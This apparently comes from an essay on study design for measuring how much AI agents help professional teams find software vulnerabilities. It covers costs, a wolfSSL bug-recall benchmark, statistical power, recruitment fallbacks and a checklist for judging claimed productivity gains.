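Few universities could pay $1.36 million for this study, though that is little for a developer that has committed up to $100 million in model credits. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical power. That is a good aim if the question is how AI changes the way people work, and recordings from five projects would be enough to answer much of it. But description doesn't help a manager who has to divide a budget, or a reader who wants to know whether a claimed fivefold gain is true.

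A cheaper design is to search an old version of one project and count how many of the bugs made public since then are found. Wu and colleagues used this method to compare several AI harnesses on wolfSSL, an encryption library, with 64 vulnerabilities fixed in later releases. A program checked whether each report named the right file and function, and its results matched human judgement in 59 of 63 test cases. All four arms could search such a target for $80,000 or less, and the study would need no blind panel or disclosure.

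The answer key needs to list many known bugs. Wu and colleagues first had only nine, and Anthropic's open-source harness found none of them. Once they had 64, it found 15. A measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points either way with nine bugs, and about 12 with 64.

The main limitation of this design is that one project can't show how the ratio varies between projects. The design also gives no credit for new discoveries, and a model may have read about the fixes. In the wolfSSL test, 21 of the 64 bugs were not found by any harness, and nobody knows how many more remain undisclosed.

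The results from the arms that use AI will largely be out of date by the time the study appears, as RAND's experience showed, but the unassisted results stay useful for longer. When a new model comes out, the organisers can rerun just the agents on the same 17 frozen versions. That costs at most $340,000, and less in practice because the panel has already judged many of the bugs. The rerun doesn't measure how people would work with the new model. It is also fair only to models whose training data ends before the bugs became public, so the baseline may last a year or less.

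The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can recruit experts who will work without AI. The constructed study asks each team to give up AI for only three paid days, and the team uses agents on its other project. If recruitment still fails, one group of teams can use the current model and the other last year's, as in METR's pilot study. This version, with two arms and 17 projects, costs $680,000.

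This design cannot estimate AI's total uplift, and the difference it has to detect is probably smaller. If s falls to 0.6 because the two conditions are so alike, 17 projects are enough to detect a 1.5-fold gain. Detecting a 1.3-fold gain would take about 41 projects and $1.64 million, more than the original study. The design solves the recruitment problem, but it saves money only if missing small improvements is acceptable.

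### A checklist for someone else's claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a useful test: a well-founded claim fits into one sentence that names the people, the task, the AI, the alternative, the effect with its interval, and the period. A claim about productivity also needs the cost. For the invented study, the sentence would be: "In 17 projects of 20,000 to 100,000 lines, two-person professional teams with agents found 2.0 times as many validated vulnerabilities (95% interval 1.2 to 3.3) as similar teams with ordinary tools, for $20,000 per project over one month." If a claim leaves gaps in that sentence, these questions help to find out what is missing:

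- Who was the comparison, how skilled were they, and did they have fuzzers and analysers?
- Is the ratio at equal budget, equal output or equal time, and at what level of spending?
- Does the cost include failed runs, setup, supervision and checking, on both sides?
- Who judged the findings, and did they know which side had made them?
- Who chose the software, and who had already searched it?
- How many projects and how many runs lie behind the number, and how wide is the interval?
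- Did anyone publish the main measure before seeing the results?
- What did the people find that the AI missed?
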